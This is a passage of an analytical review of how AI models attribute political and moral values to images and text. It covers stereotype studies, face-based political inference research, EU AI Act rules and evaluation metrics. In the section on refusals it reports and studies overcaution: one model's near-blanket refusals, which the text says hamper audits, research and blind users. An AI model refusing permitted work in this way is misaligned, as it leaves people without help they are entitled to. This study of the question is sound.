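where p(c) is the share of images of type c. If all the images are of one type, N is 1, and if they are spread evenly over five types, it is 5. For the positive prompts, the average was only 4.7. For "success", 62.8 percent of the images showed a man in a suit at an office desk, which by itself keeps N for the pooled images below 2.6. For "pleasure", the most common scene was a woman in swimwear on a beach.

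Gender followed the same stereotypes. Men appeared in 82 percent of the images for "ambitious" and 87 percent for "creative", while women were more common for "freedom" and "enjoying life". De Rosa Palmini and colleagues also compared the images with situations that people from several countries had listed for the same values. They grouped the scenes into broader situations and found that the effective number of situations was 15.2 for people and 3.5 for the models. For success, people mentioned exams and athletic training, while the models mostly drew office work. Part of the difference in variety may come from pooling many people's answers across countries.

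This is much stronger evidence about visual stereotypes than Zhang's few steered pictures, but it doesn't test political ideology or whether there is a shared internal direction. It does suggest another explanation for the Janus-Pro results, which is that a stern face or stiff posture might come from stereotypes about power or status that overlap with the political direction. Counting clothes, expressions and settings in hundreds of steered pictures, and comparing them with pictures made from prompts about power and tradition, would help separate these stereotypes from the political direction.

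## Do models judge images as they judge the same content in text?

If words and pictures activate the same political associations inside a model, a photograph and a faithful description of it should get similar judgements. Researchers can test this prediction by giving a model the same content in both forms. So far, the closest comparisons use moral dilemmas rather than political content. Most evidence on political skew comes from written questions about what the model would support.

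### Alignment and attribution

Value alignment concerns how a model should act and speak, whereas value attribution concerns the values it assigns to other people or images. A model may label every soldier a conservative even if it never takes sides on immigration, or describe both sides' immigration posters accurately even if its own answers strongly favor one side. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes alignment research for often leaving the word "values" undefined. Without a definition, readers can more easily mistake a finding about a model's own stance for one about how it describes others.

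*Polistemics* (2026) comes close to testing attribution in text by scoring how well models relay political information. In the baseline condition, scores for the German parties were between 94 and 99 percent. The gaps between parties grew when the information was imperfect. In the worst case, where the information was absent, Qwen scored 28 points lower on the left-wing party Die Linke than on the others. Most of the gaps came from unfaithful summaries and badly expressed uncertainty, and partiality contributed little, so a model can describe one party worse than another without favouring either.

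### Why text training may not carry over

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, note that developers apply safety measures mostly to language, while vision encoders usually learn from uncurated web images and captions. This is one of several reasons to doubt that findings from text will apply to images.

A written question usually names its topic. When someone asks about border security, the model can recognize that the subject is contested, and training can teach it to answer carefully. A photograph of soldiers beside a wall may come with only a request for a caption. It also contains many cues, such as faces, uniforms, the weather and a flag at the edge of the frame, with no indication of which ones matter.

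Matched examples are also harder to make with images than with text. A researcher can replace "undocumented immigrant" with "illegal alien" in a sentence without changing any other word. Changing a migrant's clothes in a photograph may also change the apparent season, country, religion and income, and the editing can alter other parts of the picture. This makes it harder to train a model to treat two sides alike and to test whether it does.

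### What the text tests found

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* had language models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions. The models were given only the clauses that propose an action, without the persuasive preamble. A regression fitted to the parties' votes and to expert ratings of the parties then placed the models on the same map.

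The models scored centre-left on economics in the Netherlands and Norway, and closer to the centre in Spain. On the Dutch cultural axis they scored about 5 to 6, near moderate and mildly traditional parties, while the progressive parties scored 1 to 2. So "left-leaning" describes their economic positions better than their cultural ones, at least in the Netherlands.

The models also agreed most often with left-wing parties, but a general tendency to say yes could explain part of this. If a left-wing party supports 80 percent of motions and a right-wing party supports 40 percent, a model that always votes "for" will agree with the left-wing party 80 percent of the time and the right-wing party 40 percent of the time, whatever the motions propose.

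A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing each motion with itself. The researchers named a party as the motion's source and measured how the vote changed:

bias(x) = (100 / n) × Σᵢ (R(x, i) − R(i))

The test compared whether a model supported a motion when a named party proposed it with whether it supported the same motion when no party was named. Support mostly fell when the named party was conservative or far-right, and GPT-4o mini showed this clearly in all three countries. There were exceptions, such as Mistral-7B, whose support fell for nearly every Norwegian party. All the models were small or are now old, so the result is good evidence that models of that generation reacted to party names, but weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

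Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, examined how far such results depend on the test. They gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the Political Compass Test, a web questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social axis, each running from −10 to 10. For each model and level of numerical precision they sampled 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other features, covering 14 languages. If C is the resulting coordinate and s the combination used, the variation splits into two parts:

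Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

The first part is the model's uncertainty between answers to a single prompt, and the second is how much its average position changes from prompt to prompt. Lowering the temperature shrinks the first part, but in the larger models the second part grew to replace it. A model that always gives the same answer to one prompt can therefore look more stable than it is.

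Most of the models still leaned towards the left-libertarian corner. About 70 percent of the largest Gemma model's answers pointed that way, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. For the smallest, the share was exactly half, so it scored near the centre because its answers did not depend on what the statements said, not because it held moderate views. Changing the language often moved the coordinates by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Answer order matters even more if researchers don't control for it, since a program that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 4.36 points towards authoritarianism.

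The type of question can change whether a model leans left or right. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that models leaned left on the abstract principles in a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire but centre-right on specific referendum bills. Its preferred explanation is that models reject more proposals of every kind when the trade-offs are explicit, which favours the status quo. The Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish motions were also specific, but their stripped-down wording may have hidden many of the trade-offs. Text tests are therefore evidence of a modest left lean in many models under many conditions, but they give little reason to expect the same degree of lean in a new setting such as photographs.

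### Must an aligned model lean left?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that models trained to be helpful, harmless and honest must lean left, so developers can't remove the lean without giving up alignment. Harmlessness in practice means avoiding hate speech, exclusion and unfair treatment, which are central concerns of progressive politics. Honesty means following the best available evidence, and denial of climate change or vaccine efficacy is more common on the far right. Hagendorff considers "bias" the wrong word for this lean, because real neutrality would imply moral relativism or indifference to harm.

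Hagendorff concedes that a conservative framework might add loyalty, authority and sanctity, and that current alignment guidelines don't explicitly encode them. The best reply builds on this concession. If the lean comes partly from which values the guidelines include, developers could choose differently. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, write that current technology can produce a model with the values of a national-conservative or a devout traditionalist as well as those of an environmentalist. They don't recommend any of these, but propose a fixed minimum of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for different value trade-offs above it. Honesty would then settle what a model says about vaccines, while models could still differ in how they weigh border security against the welfare of migrants.

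Much of Hagendorff's evidence also consists of averages, such as lower inequality under left-wing governments or greater openness among liberals. Such averages can make a left lean likely but not necessary.

Some test results also support the reply. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six models on pairs of requests from opposing political sides, and a model graded whether both sides got equally good help. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, two Claude models scored 95 and 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors in which users saw a left slant in popular models, and a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral and more trusted. These findings show that a visible slant isn't inevitable, but a model that helps both sides equally can still have an underlying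 preference and favour one side when it has to vote.

Researchers also disagree about the source of the lean. Models first learn from huge amounts of text, a stage called pre-training, and Hagendorff attributes the lean mainly to the training that follows. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) points to pre-training, where 80 to 86 percent of the documents from outlets with a known leaning came from left-leaning ones. But 74 of the 94 outlets on the paper's list, or 79 percent, count as left-leaning, so the imbalance partly reflects which outlets are on the list.

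A political lean in a model's own opinions, whatever its cause, would not justify errors about other people's opinions. Honesty requires a model to identify a conservative poster as conservative. Hagendorff's argument therefore does not justify GPT-4o mini's tendency to label candidates' faces as liberal.

### Do the companies test images?

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with versions of each from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Its stated scope is ChatGPT's text-based responses. Anthropic's evaluation uses 1,350 pairs of written requests on 150 topics. Neither evaluation describes any prompts that include images.

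Both evaluations also concern alignment. OpenAI's five measures cover whether the model dismisses the user's view, amplifies it, voices political opinions, covers only one side or refuses without good reason. None of them measures whether the model describes a third party's politics correctly. Anthropic wants Claude to explain each side's views in terms that side would accept, which is closer to attribution, but the scores measure how evenly Claude treats the two requests.

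OpenAI found that its models stayed close to objective on neutral questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, especially liberal ones. The test would be worth repeating with pictures, because a photograph can be as charged as any question and it is unclear whether it has the same effect. Motoki (2025) did study pictures, but only ones that ChatGPT had generated, and found that the size and direction of their political skew depended on the theme.

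### Pictures that models say they like

In *Value-Spectrum*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured models' own preferences about images. They collected screenshots from 50,191 short videos on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, then used CLIP to find screenshots that match keywords for Schwartz's ten values. For each of these, they asked a model, "Do you like the content of this image?" The score for a value is the percentage of "yes" answers.

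Li and colleagues report a general preference for universalism and benevolence over stimulation and power. Averaged over their eight models, universalism and benevolence each score 73, power 64 and stimulation 55. But tradition also scores 73, and self-direction 71. The models' answers therefore favored pictures of traditional life about as often as pictures linked to equality and global concern, which doesn't suggest a simple left lean.

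Some scores mostly reflect how readily a model answers yes. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored between 82 and 94 on every value, and InternVL2 between 26 and 54. Each score is also imprecise because it rests on only about 50 answers (ten keywords per value and five pictures per keyword). A score of 70, for example, has a standard error of about 6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap between universalism (70) and stimulation (34) is too large to be due to chance, but a 10-point gap could be.

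A model's preference for a picture doesn't show which value it attributes to that picture. A model might correctly identify power in a military parade but prefer a different picture, or prefer a picture of a handshake without connecting it to any value. The value labels come from CLIP's keyword search, and the models never have to name a value. Li and colleagues also didn't ask the models the same question about written descriptions, so their results can't show whether the visual format changes a model's preferences.

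### One dilemma in three formats

Yang and colleagues did make that comparison. They built a generator for moral dilemmas such as whether to divert a runaway trolley, and gave each dilemma to six models in three formats:

- *Text*: the model reads a written description.
- *Caption*: the model first describes the picture and copies out the words in it, then judges from its own description and transcript.
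- *Image*: the model sees the picture and answers directly.

Each picture shows a scene in the style of a simple video game, with a description of the dilemma written into it. The image condition therefore tests both whether a model can read the dilemma in the picture and how it responds to the scene. The models were LLaVA-v1.6-34B, two sizes of Qwen3-VL, Llama-3.2-90B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They had to answer yes or no, at temperature zero.

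One experiment varied how many people would live or die. In text, Llama chose to act about 10 percent of the time when acting would save one person and kill ten, and about 60 percent when it would save ten and kill one. With images, it acted 30 to 35 percent of the time regardless of the numbers. LLaVA acted about 10 percent of the time in text and nearly always with images. But the numbers hardly affected LLaVA's answers in any format, so it may just answer yes more often when given an image. Gemini remained sensitive to the numbers in all three formats, and the larger Qwen model was more consistent than the smaller one.

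Yang and colleagues also tested how models choose between conflicting moral foundations, such as loyalty to a friend and fairness. In text, most models weighted the foundations fairly evenly. With captions, GPT-4o mini and the smaller Qwen model put more weight on care and loyalty. With images, LLaVA did the same and gave little weight to authority and purity, while all of Llama's preferences weakened. These shifts have no clear political direction, because liberals stress care and conservatives give more weight to loyalty than liberals do.

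Preferences about whose life to save changed more uniformly. In text, the models strongly preferred humans to animals and also favoured the young over the old, women over men and the poor over the rich. These preferences weakened with captions and nearly vanished with images. Yang and colleagues describe this as a loss of value distinctions. That description seems right for humans and animals, but many people would welcome a model that doesn't rank lives by sex or wealth.

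Another result seems to contradict this one. In a trolley experiment, the characters' traits accounted for 58 percent of the influence on the smaller Qwen model's decisions with captions and 95 percent with images. Yang and colleagues interpret this as stronger demographic bias. But these percentages are shares of a total, so the traits' share would rise if the number of lives stopped affecting the decisions, even if the traits' absolute effect stayed the same or shrank.

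The models also became more willing to act when acting required using someone as a means or when it benefited the decision-maker. The table shows each factor's effect in log odds, where a negative number means the factor makes action less likely.

| Model and factor | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, harm as a means | −0.42 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| LLaVA, benefit to oneself | −0.17 | −0.05 | 0.46 |

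For LLaVA, the change from −0.17 to 0.46 means that self-benefit went from lowering the odds of acting by about 16 percent to raising them by about 58 percent.

### Does the verdict depend on the picture?

In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied the more common case in which a model gets a picture and separate text. They paired 8,444 generated images with 21,977 written actions, usually several per image. Three people rated how acceptable each action was in the pictured situation, from 1 to 5, and said whether their judgement rested on the text, the image or both. For instance, accepting an opened bottle of water from a stranger sounds risky, but raters judged it neutral when the picture showed an overheated person and a concerned older adult in a public place. Only 18 percent of the ratings rested on the text alone.

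All six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on NDCG, a standard ranking measure. But an image has only 2.6 actions on average, and short lists can get high NDCG scores even when they are ranked badly. The simplest version of NDCG divides each rating by log₂(position + 1), adds up the results, and divides the sum by that of the ideal order. For two actions rated 4 and 2, the wrong order still scores 0.86, so a random order would average 0.93.

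Park and colleagues' stricter test takes pairs of actions for the same image whose average ratings from annotators differ by at least a point, and checks whether the model ranks them in the same order. The models scored 53 to 62 percent, depending on the prompt, while guessing would score 50 percent. Individual annotators agreed with the order implied by the other two annotators' ratings 72 percent of the time. Models get half credit for rating both actions the same, so coarse ratings explain some of the shortfall.

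Park and colleagues then examined the models' written reasoning. Where people had relied on the image, alone or together with the text, a language model classified 54 to 79 percent of the models' explanations as not needing the image to reach the verdict. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate, 79 percent, although it almost never invented visual details. The classifications matched those of human checkers on only 71.5 percent of a sample, but a separate test supports the results. When the researchers replaced the image with a grey patch, the rating often stayed the same, even for explanations that seemed to depend on the image.

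Pictures changed the models' answers a great deal in Yang and colleagues' study but too little in Park and colleagues', and the placement of the words may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues' image condition put the dilemma's text inside the picture, while Park and colleagues supplied the action as ordinary text, which the models mostly followed. If the same holds for politics, a caption about "invasion" could determine which values a model attributes to a photograph of migrants.

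### Weaker perception or weaker alignment?

A model might judge pictures differently because it fails to perceive what they show, or because the moral behaviour it learned from text doesn't carry over to visual input. The caption condition helps to separate these explanations, because it splits the overall change into two steps:

image − text = (caption − text) + (image − caption)

If a model misread the pictures, its captions would contain the same mistakes, so its answers based on captions should already differ from those based on the original text. In the experiment on numbers of lives, the two sets of answers mostly matched, and every model's transcripts were at least 95 percent similar to the original words. Misreading therefore can't explain most of the gap between answers to images and answers to text in that experiment. It remains a possible explanation in the trolley experiment,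 where the similarity fell to 84 percent for Llama and 67 percent for GPT-4o mini, partly because Yang and colleagues counted refusals to transcribe as failures.

Adding detail to a dilemma can change a model's judgement, even when all of it is text. For Llama and harm as a means, this first step accounts for 0.18 of the total change of 0.48, or 38 percent.

The second step doesn't isolate alignment either. In the caption condition, the model writes out the relevant facts before it decides, while in the image condition it has to read, interpret and judge with only a one-word answer. Letting it describe the picture first and then answer with the picture still in view would show how much this difference matters. Testing it on a picture of the dilemma's text on a blank background would also help, by separating the effect of reading from that of the scene.

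Yang and colleagues favour the explanation that safety training on text doesn't carry over to visual input. As evidence, they note that Gemini refused less often with images, but its refusals were already rare, falling from 1.06 to 0.51 percent in one experiment and from 0.55 to 0.06 percent in another. The differences between models don't fit the explanation neatly. Yang and colleagues say LLaVA had the least safety training of the six, so its answers should have changed least, but they changed most. Since the six models also differ in size, design and training data, a better test would compare one model before and after its safety training, in all three formats.

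## Can a person's politics be read from a face, and should a model try?

When a picture includes a placard or caption, a model can take much of its answer from the words. With a plain portrait, it has to judge the sitter's politics from the face. Researchers at Stanford University have found that faces carry some information about politics, but far too little to judge one person. Answering anyway also raises privacy questions and, in the European Union, legal ones.

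### A million profile pictures

Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, used profile pictures of 1,085,795 people from Facebook and a dating website in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. A face-recognition network turned each tightly cropped face into 2,048 numbers, and a regression learned to separate self-described liberals from self-described conservatives. Given one liberal and one conservative, it correctly identified which was which 72 percent of the time. People are right about 55 percent of the time in similar tasks. When both people had the same age, gender and ethnicity, the regression's accuracy fell by only about 3.5 points.

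It is easier to tell which of two faces belongs to a conservative than to label a single face. If the regression's scores are normally distributed and there are equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, getting 72 percent of pairs right corresponds to getting about 66 percent of single faces right. Kosinski also excluded about half of the dating website's users, who had called themselves centrists, picked another label or said they didn't know.

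People choose their own profile pictures, so the regression may have picked up on pose, make-up or lighting. Head angle alone gave 58 percent accuracy, and all the visible features Kosinski measured gave 59 percent combined. Kosinski acknowledged that better measurements of such features might account for the whole result, and that the result doesn't imply that liberals and conservatives are born with different faces.

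### 591 faces in a laboratory

Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024), in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation*, tried to remove these choices. They photographed people recruited at a private American university and used the pictures of 591 of them. Participants wore identical black T-shirts, removed their jewellery and make-up, shaved any facial hair and pulled back their hair. They looked straight at the camera with a neutral expression. Five questions about voting and political attitudes gave each person a score from conservative to liberal.

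To control for demographics, the researchers first predicted this score, y, from age, gender and ethnicity, and kept what was left over:

y′ = y − (a + b₁ × age + b₂ × gender + b₃ × ethnicity)

They then used LASSO regression to predict y′ from 256 numbers that a face-recognition network had computed for each face. LASSO penalises large weights, as ridge regression does, but also sets many of them to zero. They predicted each person's score with a model fitted to the other 590 people, so nobody's own answers influenced their predicted score.

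| Prediction | Correlation with actual politics | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| From age, gender and ethnicity | 0.23 | 5% |
| From the face, with age, gender and ethnicity controlled | 0.22 | 5% |
| From both together | 0.31 | 10% |
| From the size of the lower face, white participants only | 0.11 | 1% |
| By one human rater, same controls | 0.02 | 0% |
| By 11 human raters together, same controls | 0.21 | 4% |

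The correlation of 0.22 has a 95 percent interval of 0.15 to 0.30, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. It is also small. The typical error was 97.6 percent as large as it would have been if the regression had given everyone the average score. If both scores are normally distributed, the chance of putting two randomly chosen people in the right order is

1/2 + arcsin(0.22)/π ≈ 0.57

compared with 0.50 for a coin toss. The same formula gives the chance of putting one person on the correct side of the median, so about 430 of every 1,000 people would end up on the wrong side. (The 57 percent isn't comparable with the 72 percent from 2021, because random pairs include people who largely agree. On the scale of correlations, the 2021 result is 0.38.)

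Most participants in this sample were liberal, so guessing "liberal" every time would probably have beaten the 57 percent accuracy achieved by judging faces.

### Can people do it too?

Kosinski and colleagues report that human raters did about as well as the algorithm, with a correlation of 0.21, but the evidence for the human figure is much weaker. It comes from averaging 11 ratings per face, and only 145 faces had that many. A single rating had a correlation of 0.02 with the person's politics, which is indistinguishable from zero.

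Averaging can't easily turn 0.02 into 0.21. If one rating has correlation r₁ with the truth, and different people's ratings of the same face have correlation c with one another, then the average of k ratings has correlation

r₁ × √k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

This is highest when c is zero, where 11 ratings give 0.02 × √11, or about 0.07. The rest of the increase probably reflects chance and which 145 faces had enough ratings. The correlation was 0.16 for the 94 faces with at least 12 ratings and 0.02 for the 59 with at least 13. Kosinski and colleagues attribute this drop to the small number of faces, but the same instability affects the 0.21. The study therefore gives little reason to think that an ordinary viewer can see a stranger's politics in a neutral face.

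### From students to politicians

The researchers then applied a regression trained on the white participants to profile pictures of 3,401 national legislators. Its predictions correlated at 0.13 with whether a legislator belonged to a left-leaning or a conservative party, so they accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation. The correlation was 0.15 in the United States and Canada and 0.08 in the United Kingdom. It was positive for men and women, for Black and white politicians, and for smiling and unsmiling faces.

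A regression trained on students worked to some extent on older politicians, which is good evidence that the laboratory result wasn't peculiar to one campus. It is weaker evidence that ordinary voters' faces reveal their politics. Kosinski and colleagues point out about earlier studies that politicians' faces may differ because the two sides' voters prefer different-looking candidates.

### Objections and replies

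One objection is that the laboratory procedure didn't remove every trace of grooming or background. Face wipes can't undo plucked eyebrows, and the regression relied partly on the area around the eyebrows and eyes. Kosinski and colleagues checked several other explanations and found that skin colour, eye colour and software's estimates of facial expression didn't predict politics. Those checks make a tan or a faint smile an unlikely cause, but they don't rule out eyebrow grooming.

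The control for ethnicity is also crude, because it only separates people who looked white to three research assistants from everyone else. The results were similar among the 436 white participants alone, but white Americans also differ in ancestry and social class, which could affect both their faces and their politics. Kosinski and colleagues allow for such explanations. They suggest that faces could shape how others treat people and so shape their views, that genes or upbringing could affect both faces and views, or that habits such as diet could alter the face. The study supports a weak statistical association but doesn't test which of these explanations is right.

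The participants were also young (22 on average), mostly liberal and from one university. Kosinski and colleagues reply that this probably understated the association, because habits had had little time to affect the participants' faces and their views varied little. A more modern algorithm might also do better. All this is plausible, but the lower correlation for politicians doesn't support it. Kosinski told PsyPost that much of the signal in social media pictures probably comes from choices such as expression and head position, which fits the drop from 0.38 to 0.22, though the much smaller training sample could also explain the drop.

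Other critics object to the whole line of research. According to The Debrief's *Disturbing Study Says Facial Recognition Can Determine Political Affiliation*, they compare it to physiognomy, the practice of judging character from faces, which people used in the 18th and 19th centuries to justify racial discrimination. Kosinski replied that physiognomists lacked good evidence for their claims, but that this doesn't make every such claim false. That is logically correct, but it doesn't address the worry that a small average difference will lend scientific authority to judgements about individuals. In an interview with Simmons (2021), Kosinski presented the work as a warning about privacy, not a breakthrough.

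The warning has some merit even at a correlation of 0.22. Suppose a campaign scores a large population by face and contacts only the tenth that looks most conservative. Under the same assumption of normal distributions, about 65 percent of those people would be on the conservative side of the median, compared with 50 percent of people chosen at random. An advertiser might find that useful, but roughly a third of the people contacted would be misclassified.

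These findings don't show that a vision-language model can do the same. Kosinski and colleagues fitted a regression to hundreds of people whose politics they knew, whereas a chatbot has had no such training. GPT-4o mini's labels for invented candidates also followed race and gender, which the Kosinski study controlled for.

### What the EU bans

Article 5(1)(g) of the EU's AI Act prohibits some of these inferences outright. The ban has applied since February 2025 and covers race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists five conditions, all of which must hold:

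- Someone sells, deploys or uses an AI system.
- The system is a biometric categorisation system, which assigns people to categories.
- It categorises people individually.
- It does so on the basis of their biometric data, such as facial features.
- It infers one of the listed characteristics.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) include an example close to Kosinski's warning, in which a system analyses faces in social media photographs, sorts people by assumed political orientation and sends them targeted messages. The guidelines also describe systems that "claim" to infer race from a voice or religion from a face, so a system can apparently be prohibited even if its inferences are inaccurate.

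The ban doesn't cover most of what a model can say about a political image. Clothing, accessories and social media activity don't count as biometric data. By the same logic, a model may describe a scene, read out a placard or analyse a published advertisement, as long as it doesn't sort the people by their faces. This can produce odd distinctions. The guidelines treat inferring religion from tattoos as prohibited, so a slogan tattooed on an arm might count as biometric data while the same slogan on a T-shirt would not.

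The ban also doesn't cover analysing a group as a whole without singling anyone out, or labelling lawfully acquired biometric datasets, for instance to check whether training data represents different groups fairly. It doesn't seem to cover audits with computer-generated faces either, since they categorise no real person. But inferences the ban doesn't cover may still be illegal. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that European data protection law treats inferred political opinions as sensitive data, which organisations may process only under exceptions such as explicit consent.

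It is less clear how the ban applies to a general-purpose chatbot. The Future of Privacy Forum stresses that a system's purpose and design are central, and nobody builds a chatbot mainly to sort faces by party. The ban would be much easier to apply to a company that used a chatbot for that purpose than to a developer whose model occasionally answers a question about the party of someone in a photo.

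The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, left this ban in place. It added two other prohibitions to Article 5, which have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendments also delay many of the rules for "high-risk" systems to 2027 and 2028. The Commission classes systems that infer sensitive traits from biometric data as high-risk if the ban doesn't cover them. Orrick also says the amendments widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which could make it easier to audit models for political stereotypes.

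### What the companies prohibit

OpenAI's rules go further than the EU's. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit evaluating or classifying individuals by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, and give "inferring sensitive attributes" as an example. This could cover guessing someone's party from their clothes or posts as well as their face. A separate page on political campaigning forbids using OpenAI's tools to decide which message each voter gets. For customers in the EU, *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* repeats the Act's ban on inferring political opinions from biometric data.

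Anthropic forbids customers to use its agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) to profile people based on protected or sensitive characteristics, or to use facial-recognition software. Its *Usage policy update* also prohibits voter targeting but is meant to allow legitimate political discussion and research.

These rules restrict customers, but how a model answers when someone uploads a portrait depends on its training, which differs greatly between models.

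### The model that refused

Gemma 4 31B, which Howard and colleagues left out of their main comparison, is the clearest case of a model that declines to answer. It refused their questions about people's values 98.4 percent of the time when the settings indicated nationality, 99.5 percent when they indicated income and 90.6 percent when they indicated religion. The highest refusal rate in the main comparison was 27 percent, and Gemma 3, an older and smaller model from the same family, almost never refused.

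Some of Gemma 4's refusals explained that a person's appearance or apparent national context can't establish their moral values. Others cited safety guidelines. The first kind is more useful because it explains why the question has no good answer. A refusal that cites guidelines could leave the user thinking that the model has an answer and is withholding it.

The few answers Gemma 4 gave were stereotyped. For a person in China it listed "filial piety", "harmony" and "discipline", and for one in Morocco "hospitality", "honor" and "modesty". So its training seems to have suppressed most answers without removing the associations behind them. These answers aren't a representative sample, since Gemma 4 may have answered only when the setting offered unusually strong cues. That might also be why it refused least often for religion, since being in a mosque or church is at least some evidence of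 belief.

### When should a model decline?

The weakness of the signal is one good reason not to guess a stranger's politics from a portrait. Privacy is another, and it would become a stronger reason if models became more accurate. A model that could guess reliably would expose something many people keep private. People can't easily hide or change their faces, and a passer-by can photograph them without asking.

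Stereotyping is another reason not to try. A wrong guess based on race or gender repeats a prejudice about a group, and a fluent explanation can make that prejudice sound like an observation. Howard and colleagues add that a model whose answers match surveys of groups can still be unsuitable for judging individuals, in which case it may be better for the model to refuse.

A chatbot's refusal does little to stop determined surveillance, however. Kosinski used an open-source face-recognition network and standard regressions, so anyone with enough labelled photographs could do the same without a chatbot. Legal limits on collecting and using facial images matter more there. Refusal mainly prevents casual misuse and keeps users from mistaking a chatbot's guess for expertise.

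Blanket refusal also makes models harder to audit. An auditor who wants to know whether a model links faces to parties has to ask it to make the link, and a refusal doesn't settle the question. OpenAI allows customers to use its models for research and evaluation but prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", which leaves some doubt about whether it would permit an outside audit of this kind. Refusals can also hamper research on campaigns, as GPT-4o's occasionally did with the German candidates.

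Blind users may lose the most if a model treats every political detail in an image as sensitive and withholds it, because they depend on the model's description. Someone who asks what is happening in a news photograph wants to know about the party badge, the flag and the words on the banner, which are public information that a sighted reader can see.

Most of these conflicts disappear if the model decides whether to answer based on the evidence an answer would need, rather than on whether the question mentions politics.

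| Request | Evidence available | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| "How does this woman vote?", with a plain portrait | Her face | Decline, and explain that a face can't show this |
| "What is this protester demanding?" | The words on a placard | Read out the placard, without assuming further beliefs |
| "Which party is this candidate from?", with a captioned poster | The caption or public records | Answer, and say where the information comes from |
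| "What are these soldiers' politics?", at a border wall | Uniforms and setting | Describe the scene, and explain that soldiers go where they are ordered |
| The same advertisement with many generated faces, in an audit | None about any real person | Answer, so that auditors can compare the results |

The last row is the hardest to put into practice, because a model usually can't tell an audit from a real attempt at profiling. Developers could instead give vetted auditors access to a version that answers these requests. OpenAI already grants approved partners exceptions to some of its rules, case by case.

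## How should visual value attribution be evaluated?

To test whether a model treats political pictures fairly, a developer has to choose a question, an answer key, a set of pictures and a scoring rule. A bad choice of any of these can hide a real skew or suggest one that doesn't exist. Much of the recent advice on these choices comes from tests of text models, but most of it also applies to images.

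### The question and the answer key

A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 percent defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 16 percent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The paper recommends defining the phenomenon precisely, scoring its components separately and controlling for unrelated skills. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) adds that fixing annotation errors and leaked test questions makes a benchmark more reliable, but a reliable benchmark can still measure the wrong thing.

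For political images, this means writing down which of the five readings the prompt asks about, then choosing a standard that fits it.

| Question | Standard | What to score |
|---|---|---|
| Which side published the image? | Publication records | Errors on each side's images |
| What does the person shown believe? | That person's own report, or surveys for whole groups | Stated probabilities, or the mix of labels for a group |
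| How does an audience rate it? | Ratings from each named group | Error for each group |
| Which moral concerns does it depict? | The full spread of annotators' labels | Distance between the two spreads |
| What stance does the model take? | No answer key, so matched images from opposing sides | Difference in treatment |

An evaluation can mark correct predictions as errors if its answer key measures something other than what the model is predicting. For example, suppose a left-wing site runs a photograph that Republicans like. A test that uses the site's political leaning as the answer key would mark a model wrong for correctly predicting Republicans' ratings.

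### When accuracy rewards exaggeration

Suppose that a test shows a model 100 people from one group. Eighty of them describe themselves as left-leaning, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them from the other 20. A model that always answers "left" is right 80 percent of the time. A model that answers "left" for a random 80 percent and "right" for the rest reproduces the group's true proportions, but it is right only

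0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

or 68 percent of the time. Accuracy therefore favours the model that treats the whole group as alike. If a second group is 40 percent left-leaning, the most accurate strategy is to call everyone in the first group left and everyone in the second right, which turns a real gap of 40 points into a gap of 100.

Comparing the mix of labels with the true mix exposes this. If p(c) is the true share of label c and q(c) is the model's share, one common distance between the two distributions is

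D = ½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|

D is 0.2 for the model that always answers "left" and about 0 for the one that matches the proportions. But D doesn't depend on which person gets which label. If a model labeled 20 left-leaning people "right" and all 20 right-leaning people "left", D would still be 0 even though 40 of the 100 labels were wrong.

A better approach is to ask the model for a probability. The Brier score is the average of (q − y)², where q is the stated probability that a person is left-leaning and y is 1 if the person is and 0 otherwise. For a model that states the same q for everyone, it equals

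0.8 × (1 − q)² + 0.2 × q²

which is lowest at q = 0.8, the true share.

| Strategy | Accuracy | D | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly left" for everyone | 80% | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Random labels in the true proportions, stated as certain | 68% | 0 | 0.32 |
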